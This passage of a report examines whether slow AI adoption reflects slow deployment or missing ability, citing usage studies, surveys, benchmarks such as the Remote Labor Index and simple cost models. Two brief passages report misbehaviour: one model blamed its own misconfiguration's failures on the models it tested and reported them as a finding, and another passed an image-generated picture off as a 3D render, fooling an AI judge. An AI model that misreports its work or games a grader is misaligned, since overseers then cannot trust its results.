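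The highest threshold was eight hours, so a request to rebuild the telephone company's entire billing system would count the same as a request for a long day's work. Readers can't tell from the published figures whether there were many such requests or none.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished. Claude made about 80% of the decisions on how to carry out the work. It took around ten actions per instruction on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. For users it rated as experts in the task, Claude took about 12 actions per instruction, compared with about five for novices.

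Someone who hands over a multi-month task also has to hand over much of the planning, because new choices keep coming up. In sessions where Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per turn, which is more than usual but still a short piece of work before the user's next message.

Heavy users let AI systems do more on their own. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, a group based mainly at the University of Washington, released a record of their daily work with Claude Code and Codex. Its roughly 4,300 sessions contain about 350,000 model steps, or around 80 per session, and the group describes long loops in which the agent works on its own. They build computing systems for AI, so their habits are weak evidence about the average user.

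The longest unattended runs may be missing from the companies' figures. Anthropic's June study leaves out non-interactive use, where nobody exchanges messages with Claude during the work, although Anthropic describes this as a substantial share of activity. Johnston and colleagues also left batch jobs out of their measure of running time. That measure adds up the time of agents running in parallel, so a high total needn't include any very long run. The 1% of OpenAI staff who used agents most reached about 71 hours of agent work a day, equivalent to three agents running around the clock.

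None of these studies counts multi-month tasks. Individual projects, such as the C compiler and the 19-day MirrorCode run, show that people sometimes leave AI systems to work for a long time, but not how often ordinary customers do it.

Newer data show only that agents are common in programming. Amplifying (2026) sampled 1,990 recent pull requests, or proposed changes to a program's code, from public projects on GitHub. As of 1 December, 17.8% carried a visible sign that an agent had been involved. This figure excludes agents that leave no sign, and it doesn't distinguish a one-line correction from a month's work.

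### From software to the wider economy

A separate 2026 study by Anthropic compares how much of each occupation's work AI could speed up with how much of it people bring to Claude. *Theoretical exposure* is based on 2023 ratings by other researchers, who scored a task 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if that would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. *Observed exposure* counts the tasks that also appear often enough in work-related use of Claude. A task gets full weight if Claude does it automatically and half weight if Claude assists a person. Tasks that take up more of the working day count for more.

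For computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure was 94% and observed exposure was 33%. Observed exposure was 75% for computer programmers alone and 67% for data entry clerks. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, were in occupations with no observed exposure.

The 61-point gap is not a direct measure of the deployment overhang. If people in an occupation used Claude for every one of their tasks but always worked alongside it, the half weight would hold observed exposure at 50%. Observed exposure also leaves out work that people do with other companies' models. The theoretical measure doesn't show whether a model can work alone, because a model that halves the time a task takes may still need human help. Its ratings also reflect what models could do in early 2023. AI does seem to go unused on some tasks for reasons other than ability. For example, the raters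 judged that a model could help to authorise drug refills, but Anthropic had not observed anyone using Claude for this. It suggested that laws, special software or the need for human checks can hold such tasks back.

Official statistics cover all AI products, but they measure only whether businesses use AI. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) draws on a biweekly survey that asks US businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. From December 2025 to early May 2026, between 17% and 20% said yes. The share was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper based on the same survey, gives 18% for November 2025 to January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Firms then expected use to reach 22% within six months. In early May, the Census Bureau put it at 19.8%.

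Older Census figures are not comparable with newer ones because the survey asked about AI "in producing goods or services" until November 2025 and now asks about AI in any business function. Poleg, who charts the series, warns against reading the jump between the two versions as growth in adoption.

A telephone company would answer yes to the Census question about AI use whether one person in marketing had used a chatbot to draft a letter last week or an agent was rebuilding the whole billing system. The Census rate therefore works best as a rough ceiling on the share of firms delegating months of work to AI. Such a firm would almost certainly say that it used AI, so the share can have been no more than about a fifth of US firms in early May 2026, and it was probably far smaller. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that even among firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business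 functions.

The consulting firm McKinsey asked specifically about agents in a survey of 1,719 people in May and June, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Among respondents from organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% said their organisation had gone beyond experiments and pilots and was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among respondents from smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

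McKinsey defines an agent as a system that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by itself. A system that looks up an account, drafts a reply and files it would qualify, even if a person could do all of this in five minutes. McKinsey's respondents are also far from typical of US business, since nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly uses AI, compared with about one firm in five in the Census survey. The rise from 27% to 40% at large organisations is therefore more informative than either figure alone.

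Profits from AI have not clearly risen so far. About 37% of respondents attributed at least some of their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes to AI, much the same as in the previous year. That figure would not change if firms that already reported small gains now had large ones. But the share who attributed at least 5% of earnings to AI and called its effect significant also stayed at about 6%. However, 80% of individuals said that AI had made them more productive.

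Few organisations reported that using AI had reduced their workforce. In the 2025 survey, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to do so over the following year. In 2026, 14% said that it had.

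## Is the gap slow deployment or missing ability?

The gap comes from both slow deployment and missing ability, and the balance between them shifted during 2026. In October 2025, the best AI system could complete only 2.5% of a set of real freelance projects well enough for a client, so customers more eager to use it would have gained little. By November 2026, the best score on the same projects was 41.3%, so slow deployment can explain much more of the gap. For work that takes months, missing ability probably still matters more, except on software that is easy to check.

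### One observation, two readings

In the dialogue that Habryka published in 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, agreed that useful AI products had come late but drew opposite lessons. They were discussing how far GPT-4 was from a system that could do the job of a remote OpenAI engineer at ten times the speed. Kokotajlo doubted that getting there would take as much as ten years and 10,000 times as much training computation, while Cotra thought that sounded about right. Since 2020 she had repeatedly misjudged how well impressive lab results would translate into economic value, so she now expected useful systems to need more ability than such results suggest.

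Kokotajlo thought she had learned the wrong lesson. He thought the delay showed that products take a lot of tedious work and need time to find a market, and that the systems themselves might be capable enough. He bet that if AI progress stopped that day and people kept building on the existing models, AI would produce orders of magnitude more economic value in 2030 than in 2023. Another participant doubted that the existing models could support even a hundredfold increase, and Kokotajlo conceded that this might be the upper limit.

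The scarcity of products could not show whether AI systems lacked ability or people were slow to deploy them. If *A* is the share of a department's work that AI systems are able to do, and *D* is the share of that work that people have handed over, then the share AI actually does is *A* × *D*. If AI does 10% of the work in a telephone company's billing department, it may be able to do all of the work but have been given only a tenth, or it may be able to do only a tenth and have been given all of that. If no new model ever came out, AI's share could still rise to 100% in the first case but would stay at 10% in the second.

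Forecasters care which explanation is right because the work of deploying AI delays automation more at a telephone company than in an AI developer's own research, whereas missing ability delays it in both.

Some cases are hard to classify. A system that quotes the wrong price lacks ability if it had the price list and still applied the wrong tariff, but not if nobody gave it the list, since competent people would have supplied it.

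### Why people still write their own emails

In 2025, when the best systems had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's tasks, Epoch AI asked why people still wrote their own emails, most of which take less than an hour. Part of the answer was that METR's tasks come mostly from software, and systems did much worse elsewhere. On OSWorld, a set of simple computer chores with a median human time of about 112 seconds, people completed around 73% of the tasks and the best systems a little over 40%. The one-hour horizon was also for 50% success, and a rough extension of METR's curve would put the horizon for 99% success at less than a minute.

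The essay's other explanation for the gap was that AI systems lack context. To answer an email about a possible job, a system needs to be told whether the recipient wants the job and when they are free. To follow up on a project, it needs a record of what two people said about it last week. A calendar is easy to provide, but providing last week's conversation might mean recording people at work. People would have to accept this, and it would raise privacy and security problems.

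The narrow range of METR's tasks and the low success rate are reasons to think ability was missing. Missing context is mostly a deployment problem, because a company could supply it at some cost. Epoch AI treated all three as limits on what AI systems could do. But under this report's definition of ability, the email example supports Kokotajlo's view at least as much as Cotra's.

People's reasons for not using AI are limited evidence of whether the gap comes from slow deployment or missing ability. In a 2025 survey by Lockey and colleagues, which Epoch AI cites, 27% of respondents had never intentionally used AI at work. Of these, 58% said that AI tools were not helpful, required or used in their work, while 14% didn't understand how to use them and 12% didn't trust them. The most common answer groups people who think AI can't help them with people whose workplaces don't use it. People who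 have never tried a tool are also poor judges of what it can do.

### A researcher tries to automate his job

Testing AI on the work of someone who wants it to succeed can rule out user reluctance as an explanation for the gap. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes such a test from February, in which Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, which published the piece, gave AI systems three tasks that he or his colleagues had done at work.

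| Task | System | Result | Ho's date for even odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website of an economic model with over 40 parameters | Claude Code | A working site, but its forecasts differed greatly from the original's and some features were missing | Late 2027 |
| Write a newsletter article from supplied survey data | Claude Opus 4.5 | Readable, but still so flawed after about 40 comments that he would rather have started again | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
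| Move a finished article from Google Docs to a newsletter platform and a website | Claude in the Chrome browser, then ChatGPT Atlas | Atlas copied the main text to the newsletter platform but made up the footnotes | Mid-2028 |

The systems did worst on the third task, which takes a person about two hours and needs no special skill. The website would take someone familiar with the model several days. Ho notes that METR's time horizons for work done by looking at a screen and clicking are 40 to 100 times shorter than its headline figures, so a five-hour horizon could shrink to three minutes.

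Ho was keen and didn't need a manager's approval, so these failures are evidence of missing ability. But he spent only 30 to 60 minutes on each task, and he says he could have done much more to help the systems. For instance, a programmer could probably have written a short script to transfer the article instead of having an agent click through menus. His results show what an experienced user gets on an ordinary working day, which may be well below what the models could do with a careful set-up.

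Newer models did better but still failed. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) extended the test to more of Epoch AI's regular work. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set a text limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. More background information about Epoch would probably not have prevented this, because GPT-6 Astra did not identify its own mistake as the cause of the failures.

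Meeting 65% of the requirements is worth much less than 65% of a finished job. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a system has a 65% chance of meeting each, independently of the rest. It would meet all ten only 1.3% of the time, but at 93% per requirement it would do so almost half the time. Real requirements are not independent, but the example shows how test scores can rise for years with little effect on use before use rises quickly. This can happen even if every customer adopts AI as soon as it works.

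Epoch AI's staff began using AI for one of their tasks once it had the ability. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. A chart is easy to check and redo, however, so a company might take much longer to hand over its billing.

### Level with experts, and 2.5% of freelance projects

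The same puzzle appears on a larger scale with GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, whose 1,320 tasks take an expert seven hours on average. By February 2026, according to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on the test, yet AI's effects on the economy remained muted. Either employers were failing to use a system as good as their staff, or GDPval's tasks are easier than an actual job.

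*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, provides good evidence for missing ability. It uses 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork, including work in 3D modelling, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. In one, a client wants an engagement ring redrawn with a differently cut stone. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the longest took over 100 hours. The AI system gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

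When the test launched in October 2025, the best system, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the freelance projects. GPT-5.2 later scored 2.5% as well, even though it matched experts on GDPval. Neither test required customers to change their routines, so slow deployment cannot explain the difference between GPT-5.2's two results.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists what went wrong in the early attempts. The work was of poor quality in 45.6% of the failures and incomplete in 35.7%, for example a video that stopped early. Files were damaged or unusable in 17.6%, and 14.8% had inconsistencies, such as a house that changed shape from one view to the next. Some failures had more than one fault.

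Part of the difference between the tests comes from the kind of work they cover. Mazeika and colleagues say GDPval covers tasks common to many professions, such as writing, web searches and administration, while their own index includes much more design and media production. GPT-5.2 may have been as good at the work GDPval covers as its score suggests. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on both tests rise, but they think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

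Scores can also change for reasons other than ability. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, put GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on its own version of GDPval. A model that far behind wins about 44% of direct comparisons. GPT-6 Astra took 24 steps per task and GPT-5.6 Sol took 45, so the newer model may have stopped too early.

The economic effects may also have been larger than they looked. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the US consumer surplus from generative AI, the value users get beyond what they pay, is $172 billion a year. Little of this value shows up in output or employment figures. But it does not explain why firms still employ people for work on which a model has matched experts.

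### From 2.5% to 41.3%

Scores on the Remote Labor Index then rose quickly. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Fable 5.2 led the 10 November ranking with 41.3%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. The 2.5% score from a year earlier showed that AI systems were far from doing real work at the time, but that is no longer true.

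Better set-ups account for some of the rise. The original tests allowed $30 per project. By July, each model had a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Claude Fable 5. A second agent also criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it. Some of what looked like missing ability in 2025 may therefore have been poor set-up. But Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% with much the same equipment as Claude Fable 5, so the choice of model also mattered.

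The July results also show how an automatically marked test can overstate ability. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on earlier models, where its verdicts matched those of human judges. But it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed only 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to model a bathroom in 3D and produce a realistic picture of it. Its model was crude, and it had made the attractive picture with an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI systems are still poor at operating the software needed to do so.

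A client may be right not to use a system that passes 15.8% of projects. Suppose Claude Fable 5 does as well on a typical $200 project as it did overall. Trying it before hiring a freelancer would save the $200 fee in 15.8% of cases, or about $32 per project on average. The run alone could cost up to $150, and somebody still has to check the result. At Claude Fable 5.2's success rate, the average saving is about $83, so trying it is worthwhile if running and checking together cost less than that. Low use in July 2026 can therefore be explained without assuming that customers were slow to adopt AI. If freelancers still do nearly all such work in a few years, it will be harder to attribute that to the models' limitations.

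The index provides little direct evidence about multi-month tasks because it leaves out projects that run for months. It also excludes work that involves talking to the client. Within its range, longer projects were no harder for the models than shorter ones. The models failed at some jobs that are quick for people, such as transcribing music, but finished some work in minutes that takes a person hours. METR's curve relies on the assumption that success falls as human time rises, so it doesn't fit varied work like this.

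### Is a project more than its tasks?

Steve Newman, who co-created what became Google Docs, doubts that AI systems that master tasks will therefore master projects. In Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, he compares two of his own projects. Three people built the first version of Google Docs in four months, or about one person-year. They could keep the whole system in their heads and fix problems as they came up. Scalyr, his later company, spent roughly 100 person-years on a program for analysing huge quantities of log data. Fixing its problems one at a time would not have worked, so the engineers had to look through a month of incidents, find a pattern, and make one change that prevented a whole category of them. When the largest customer left, they spent months deciding what the product should be and years rebuilding it around speed.

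Newman argues that doing one part of a project changes how a person does the rest. An engineer who repairs one part of a billing system may notice something odd about the customer data, and after twenty such observations may rethink the whole design. If a separate agent does each repair and then loses its memory, no agent has all twenty observations. This would be a missing ability, so more enthusiasm from customers would not fix it. Agents might keep part of what they learn by taking good notes, as they do in the long software runs, but only if they can tell which observations will matter later.

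He concluded that AI will not fully automate software engineering until it can lead projects of 100 person-years. In late 2025, when the horizon was two hours and doubling every seven months, he estimated that AI would reach this point around the beginning of 2035, plus perhaps a few years to go from 50% success to full competence. Newer models bring the date forward. The horizon was 16 hours in May 2026, and reaching 200,000 hours (100 person-years) would take another 13.6 doublings, or until late 2030 at four months per doubling and spring 2034 at seven. Both dates assume that the trend continues to tasks thousands of times longer than METR's longest, and Newman's argument gives more reason to doubt this assumption than any other step.

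A reader who does research on language models replied that projects in his field usually last three or four months and rarely more than nine. He expected that by 2028 AI would be able to handle projects that now take two or three researchers three to six months. If he is right, Newman's threshold is far too high for AI research, and AI could speed up that research years before it can run a company like Scalyr.

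### Amodei and Patel on learning at work

In a February 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the case for missing ability to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Patel suspected that people blame slow diffusion when a model cannot do the job. He argued that an AI worker ought to be easier to take on than a person, because it can read a company's documents in minutes and a firm that is happy with one copy can have as many more as it wants. Companies hire people all the time, despite the trouble, so if they don't take on AI as readily, it probably lacks something that people have. Patel thought the missing ability was learning on the job. A human video editor becomes much more useful over six months by picking up a client's preferences, whereas a model starts afresh.

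Amodei answered that diffusion is a real limit, although AI is spreading much faster than earlier technologies did. A programmer can start using Claude Code at once, but a large company has to get it through legal, security and compliance checks first. He agreed that existing models fell short of what he expected within a few years. He also thought that broad training and the ability to read a great deal of material at once might together replace much of what people learn at work. In programming, a model can learn much of what it needs by reading the existing code. Patel doubted that many other jobs have such a written record.

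Amodei's explanation fits large companies better than individuals and small firms, which need few approvals but still do most of their work themselves. Patel's comparison with hiring leaves out the contracts, managers and courts that companies have for dealing with human workers. Very little of this exists for AI, so hiring a person may be easier only because it is familiar.

Epoch AI's October test gives some support to Patel's point about learning. When the staff asked Claude Fable 5.1 to design a graphic and gave it many examples of their style, it produced a chart cluttered with too much information. The model had the context but didn't use it well. But a new designer might also need a few rounds of correction, so a fairer test would give the model the same corrections and compare its tenth graphic with its first.

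### Tests that could separate the explanations

**One test is to improve the set-up while keeping the same model.** If results improve a lot, the ability was already there. On a leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work*, MiniMax M3.1 Flash passed 29.5% of tasks in both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Both are mature products, so this shows only that switching between two good set-ups made no difference. The Center for AI Safety says that its critic agent improved results on freelance projects but doesn't give the size of the gain. Greenblatt's better prompts and scaffolding made much more difference on long software projects. So far, the evidence for hidden ability is strongest where the results are easy to check.

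**Comparing skilled users with ordinary ones** gives a rough measure of unused ability, because a system can do whatever its best users get it to do. In Anthropic's data, Claude did more per instruction for experts than for novices, but the two groups may have brought different tasks. A proper comparison would give them the same ones. Epoch AI's staff study these systems for a living and still could not hand over most of the work they tested, which suggests that better training for users would not be enough to let an ordinary office hand over most of its work.

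**Rising use without a new model would suggest that deployment is slow.** This is a small-scale version of Kokotajlo's bet. In arguing for a deployment overhang, Anthropic took steady growth in use as a sign that ability was not the limit. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) weakens that inference. It uses more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of how AI did on over 6,000 text-based job tasks, and finds that ability mostly improves broadly and continuously, with few sudden jumps. We would therefore expect use to grow steadily whether the limit was deployment or ability. A better test would be to follow customers who keep the same version of a model for six months and see whether they give it longer tasks.

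New firms can help show whether the gap comes from slow deployment or missing ability. A telephone company founded this year has no old billing program, no established approval process and no staff whose jobs would change. If old routines are the main obstacle, it should need far fewer people per customer than an established rival, but if ability is missing, it will have to hire people for the same work. New firms also tend to have simpler products and fewer customers with unusual contracts, so they would need fewer billing staff even without AI. It is therefore more useful to compare them with firms that were equally new in 2020. The surveys of AI use described earlier provide little evidence about old routines because they sort firms by size, not age.

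## Why does it take so long to put a capable system to work?

A capable system can take years to reach routine use because a firm has to do a lot of work to use it. People have to write down what they know, give the system access to records, agree on what counts as success, check the results, decide who answers for mistakes, and change the jobs it affects. Better models make only some of this work cheaper. The cost may be too high for a firm with only a few similar tasks, and a firm that expects much better models soon may have good reason to wait.

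### Replacing a billing program

Suppose an AI system can write a telephone company's new billing program, a job that would take the company's programmers several months. The company still has a lot of work to do before the program sends out real bills. *The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026) examines 51 successful AI deployments at 41 organisations, mainly through interviews with executives and project leaders. Of the hardest problems they named, 77% concerned data quality, managing change or redesigning processes. An earlier failure had preceded 61% of the projects.

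Pereira and colleagues studied only successful deployments, so they left out any that a firm abandoned because the model was not good enough. Their results show what slows firms down once a system can do the work, but not how often a system can't do it. The figures also come mostly from the people who ran the projects.

The telephone company relies on knowledge that nobody has written down. Its clerks correct certain bills by hand every month, and perhaps two of them know why. An AI system can search fifteen years of emails for these corrections, and a better model will miss fewer of them. In 88% of the cases that Pereira and colleagues studied, language models used material that earlier software couldn't handle, such as scanned documents, call transcripts and old code. But if a clerk agreed a discount by phone in 2014 and told nobody, there is no record for the model to find. Someone also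 has to decide which of the old exceptions to keep. A logistics company in the study found that most of its 750 invoice templates were repetitive and that nobody had reviewed them. Its staff had to clean up the templates before the AI system could work, then check thousands of outputs and explain the mistakes.

Next, the system needs access to the accounts, the contracts and the payment records, which belong to different departments. In 59% of the deployments for which Pereira and colleagues had this information, the data was scattered across systems with different owners. A better model can cope with inconsistent formats, but someone still has to give it permission to read two million customers' records. At one large American bank, the rules banned any software outside the bank's own network, which excluded cloud-based AI. The bank's team built a filter that replaces names, account numbers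 and amounts with false ones before a request leaves the network, then restores the real ones in the answer. Such obstacles help explain why a technology company could rebuild its customer support around AI in six months, while a major bank said that similar projects took it several years.

Then the company must define success. It can't just require the new program to match the old bills, because some of those are wrong. The finance department and the lawyers still disagree about the new tax rule. An AI system can find every account for which the two interpretations give different bills, which may reduce a vague argument to a short list, but a manager still has to choose between them. The accuracy required depends on the work. The president of the logistics company told his team that "80% is perfect for us", because he wanted to clear a backlog and could move the freed staff to other work.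 But a telephone company that sent wrong bills to a fifth of its customers would be in serious trouble.

To check the result, the company might run the old and new programs side by side for three monthly billing cycles. A better model makes fewer mistakes and can investigate each difference between the two sets of bills, but the trial still takes three months. The company could shorten it by replaying past months' billing, though this would not show how the new program handles the new tax rule with live customers.

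Firms can save effort by checking less. Pereira and colleagues found a median productivity gain of 71% where AI handled at least 80% of cases alone and people looked mainly at exceptions, compared with 30% where people approved every output. Part of the difference arises because firms tend to check less on frequent tasks whose errors are easy to fix. A firm that stopped checking its three-month projects closely could not count on the same gain.

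Someone also has to be liable. If the new program overcharges 40,000 customers, the company must know who pays for the refunds and which manager approved the launch. A more reliable model makes such a mistake less likely, but the company still has to answer both questions. The people who approve the system may have little to gain, since they take the blame if it fails and rarely get credit if it works. Legal, personnel, risk and compliance departments were the most common source of resistance in the study, at 35%, ahead of the system's users at 23%. These departments often became supporters once they helped set the rules.

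Finally, jobs change. The clerks who corrected bills now handle only the unusual ones, and the programmers maintain code they did not write. A better model can make this change larger, because it takes over more of the work. At a technology services company, six analysts used to sort 1,500 security alerts a month. With an AI system, the company handled 40,000 using the time of one and a half people, and moved the rest of the analysts' time to other security work. The manager had full authority over the project and didn't depend on other teams, which made the change much easier than it would be at the telephone company.

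Months of work can shrink quickly where few of these steps get in the way. An insurance firm in the study was quoted 5,000 hours for a team of seven to rewrite an old system. Three people using AI finished the rewrite in 600 hours.

### More code than people can review

Checking AI's work can slow down even a firm that is very keen on AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months, and the company did not limit spending on AI tools. Developers started using the tools at different times, so the study could compare each person's change in output with that of colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months.

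The average developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, the tenth month after the announcement. Part of this rise was a general trend across the company. The main estimate was that AI itself increased pull requests by 46%, and other methods gave smaller and less certain estimates.

The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number while its reviewers grew to only 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but code could slowly become harder to maintain without raising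 that share.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives weaker evidence of the same problem at other organisations. In public AI projects from 224 organisations, people reviewed a smaller share of pull requests that showed signs of AI use than of other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor, so a few very active accounts may explain it.

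The telephone company should expect less from AI than this software company got, because the telephone company's code is old. When the software company's developers started using AI, their output rose by about 44% in codebases created since 2022 and by about 12% in older ones, though the 12% increase was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Writing more code also doesn't produce proportionally more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to compare people who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. With all the tools together, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes to code), worked on 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. The most autonomous agents can't publish releases, so they add to the commit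 figure but not the release figure. Without them, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than the 30% rise in releases.

These effects were measured 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, and some releases may have come later. The data also leave out most software that firms build for internal use, such as billing systems. But Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern in four large app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose moderately and people's total use of new apps did not rise.

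Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by the human work that remains after the AI has done its part. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between the two, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. If both count equally, this gives

Y = (½A^−3 + ½H^−3)^(−1/3)

where *Y* is finished output, *A* is the amount of code, and *H* is the human work of reviewing and releasing it. All three start at 1. If *A* doubles and *H* stays the same, output rises by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and unlimited code would add almost nothing more. The equal weights are only for illustration, but other weights also give a ceiling. A better model can raise output beyond it only by taking over some of the reviewing and releasing, or by producing code that needs less of both.

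### When does the set-up pay for itself?

A firm may be able to complete every step and still lose money. Let *h* be the cost of having people do a task, *a* the cost of an AI attempt, *v* the cost of checking it, and *p* the success rate. If people catch every failure and redo the work, as in the earlier calculation about checking, the saving per task is

s = p·h − a − v

The firm also pays a set-up cost, *F*, for all the preparation. To recover it within a year, the firm needs more than *F*/*s* tasks in that time. All the figures in the table are invented.

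| | Small tasks | Three-month projects |
|---|---|---|
| Cost when people do the work (*h*) | $400 | $50,000 |
| Cost of the AI attempt (*a*) | $20 | $2,000 |
| Cost of checking (*v*) | $80 | $5,000 |
| Success rate (*p*) | 80% | 50% |
| Saving per task (*s*) | $220 | $18,000 |
| Set-up cost (*F*) | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Tasks needed in a year | 1,364 | 17 |

The telephone company may well get 1,364 billing complaints in a month, but it won't replace 17 billing programs in a year. Few firms have that many similar three-month projects, so long tasks can remain unautomated even when automating one would save far more than automating a small task.

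Cheaper AI would help little, because the company would still need 15 projects even if the attempt cost nothing. Raising the success rate from 50% to 80% would reduce the number to 10, and halving the set-up cost would reduce it to 9. Mistakes missed during checking can matter more than any of these changes. If 2% of projects contained such a mistake, and each one cost $500,000, the average saving would fall from $18,000 to $8,000, and the company would need 38 projects.

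Computer vision, an older branch of AI that interprets images, shows that many tasks can fail this test. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* summarises a study of 414 tasks in which computer vision could replace people. In one example, a small bakery's five bakers spend about 6% of their work checking food quality. A vision system that did this would save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to build.

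The study compared wages in 2022 with the cost of a system accurate enough for each task. About 80% of the vision tasks could technically be automated, but those that were also worth automating accounted for only 23% of the pay for such work. About 36% of jobs had at least one task that computer vision could do, but only 8% had one that was worth automating. Lower costs would increase automation slowly, because the cost of a system had to fall exponentially for the share worth automating to rise linearly.

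We can infer little about AI agents in 2026 from these percentages, because a vision system usually needed training for each new use, while a language model can start on many tasks from written instructions. But the rest of the set-up still costs less per firm when more firms share it. Brookings estimates that the 23% could have risen to as much as 88% if suppliers had sold systems to whole industries at competitive prices.

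A supplier could similarly spend $300,000 on a system for replacing telephone companies' billing programs and spread the cost over 50 customers. Each would pay $6,000 and recover it in a single project. But the supplier can't spread the cost of finding out what each company's clerks know across customers.

A company can also reuse set-up from one kind of project to the next. The bank that built the filter for customer data also negotiated contracts with cloud suppliers and created a system for keeping records. Its later AI projects can use all three, and most of the cost came before the first launch. If $250,000 of the telephone company's $300,000 went on reusable set-up like this, the next kind of project would cost only $50,000 to set up, and three projects a year would be enough.

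### Why a firm might wait

Fast progress in AI can make it sensible to delay automation even when it would be profitable now. Suppose the telephone company has ten three-month projects a year, and the set-up, once done, can be used for several years. With the figures in the table, starting now costs $300,000 and saves $180,000 in the first year. Next year's model may do much of the preparation and cut the set-up cost to $100,000. Waiting a year would then lose $180,000 in savings but reduce the set-up cost by $200,000, leaving the company $20,000 better off.

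Leaving out interest, waiting a year pays if

F₀ − F₁ > n·s

where *F*₀ is the set-up cost now, *F*₁ is the cost next year, and *n* is the number of projects this year. It matters a great deal what the money buys. If most of it goes on approvals, contracts and retraining, next year's model may reduce the cost by only $50,000, and waiting loses $130,000. If the new model instead makes the old set-up useless, the company has to pay again next year either way. Starting now is then worthwhile only if the first year's savings cover the entire $300,000.

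A company that waits a year for a better model may have no reason to wait again. If next year's model succeeds 80% of the time, ten projects will save $330,000 a year. Delaying another year would give up that $330,000 to save at most the remaining $100,000 of set-up cost, so the company should start next year.

Waiting to adopt AI is less attractive if people need long practice to use it well. A study by He and colleagues found that developers' output was 1.51 times its expected level three months after they started using AI, and 1.99 times after nine. But the models also improved during those months. Demirer and colleagues found that among developers who started using Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the effect on commits fell at first and levelled off, then rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 came out. This suggests that the better model mattered more than practice. If so,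 a firm that starts late gets most of the benefit at once.

The two sets of results don't settle the question. He and his colleagues tried to separate the effect of practice from that of better models, but an invented model release in August 2025 seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones. In the telephone company's case, even a little learning would change the answer. If a year of practice raised next year's success rate by five percentage points, ten projects would save another $25,000, and the company would come out $5,000 ahead by starting now.

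### Losses before gains

Firms that start early may see output per unit of input fall while people reorganise the work, then rise above its old level. Economists call this pattern the *productivity J-curve*. At the telephone company, for example, clerks who spend their mornings explaining old bills to an AI system correct fewer new ones.

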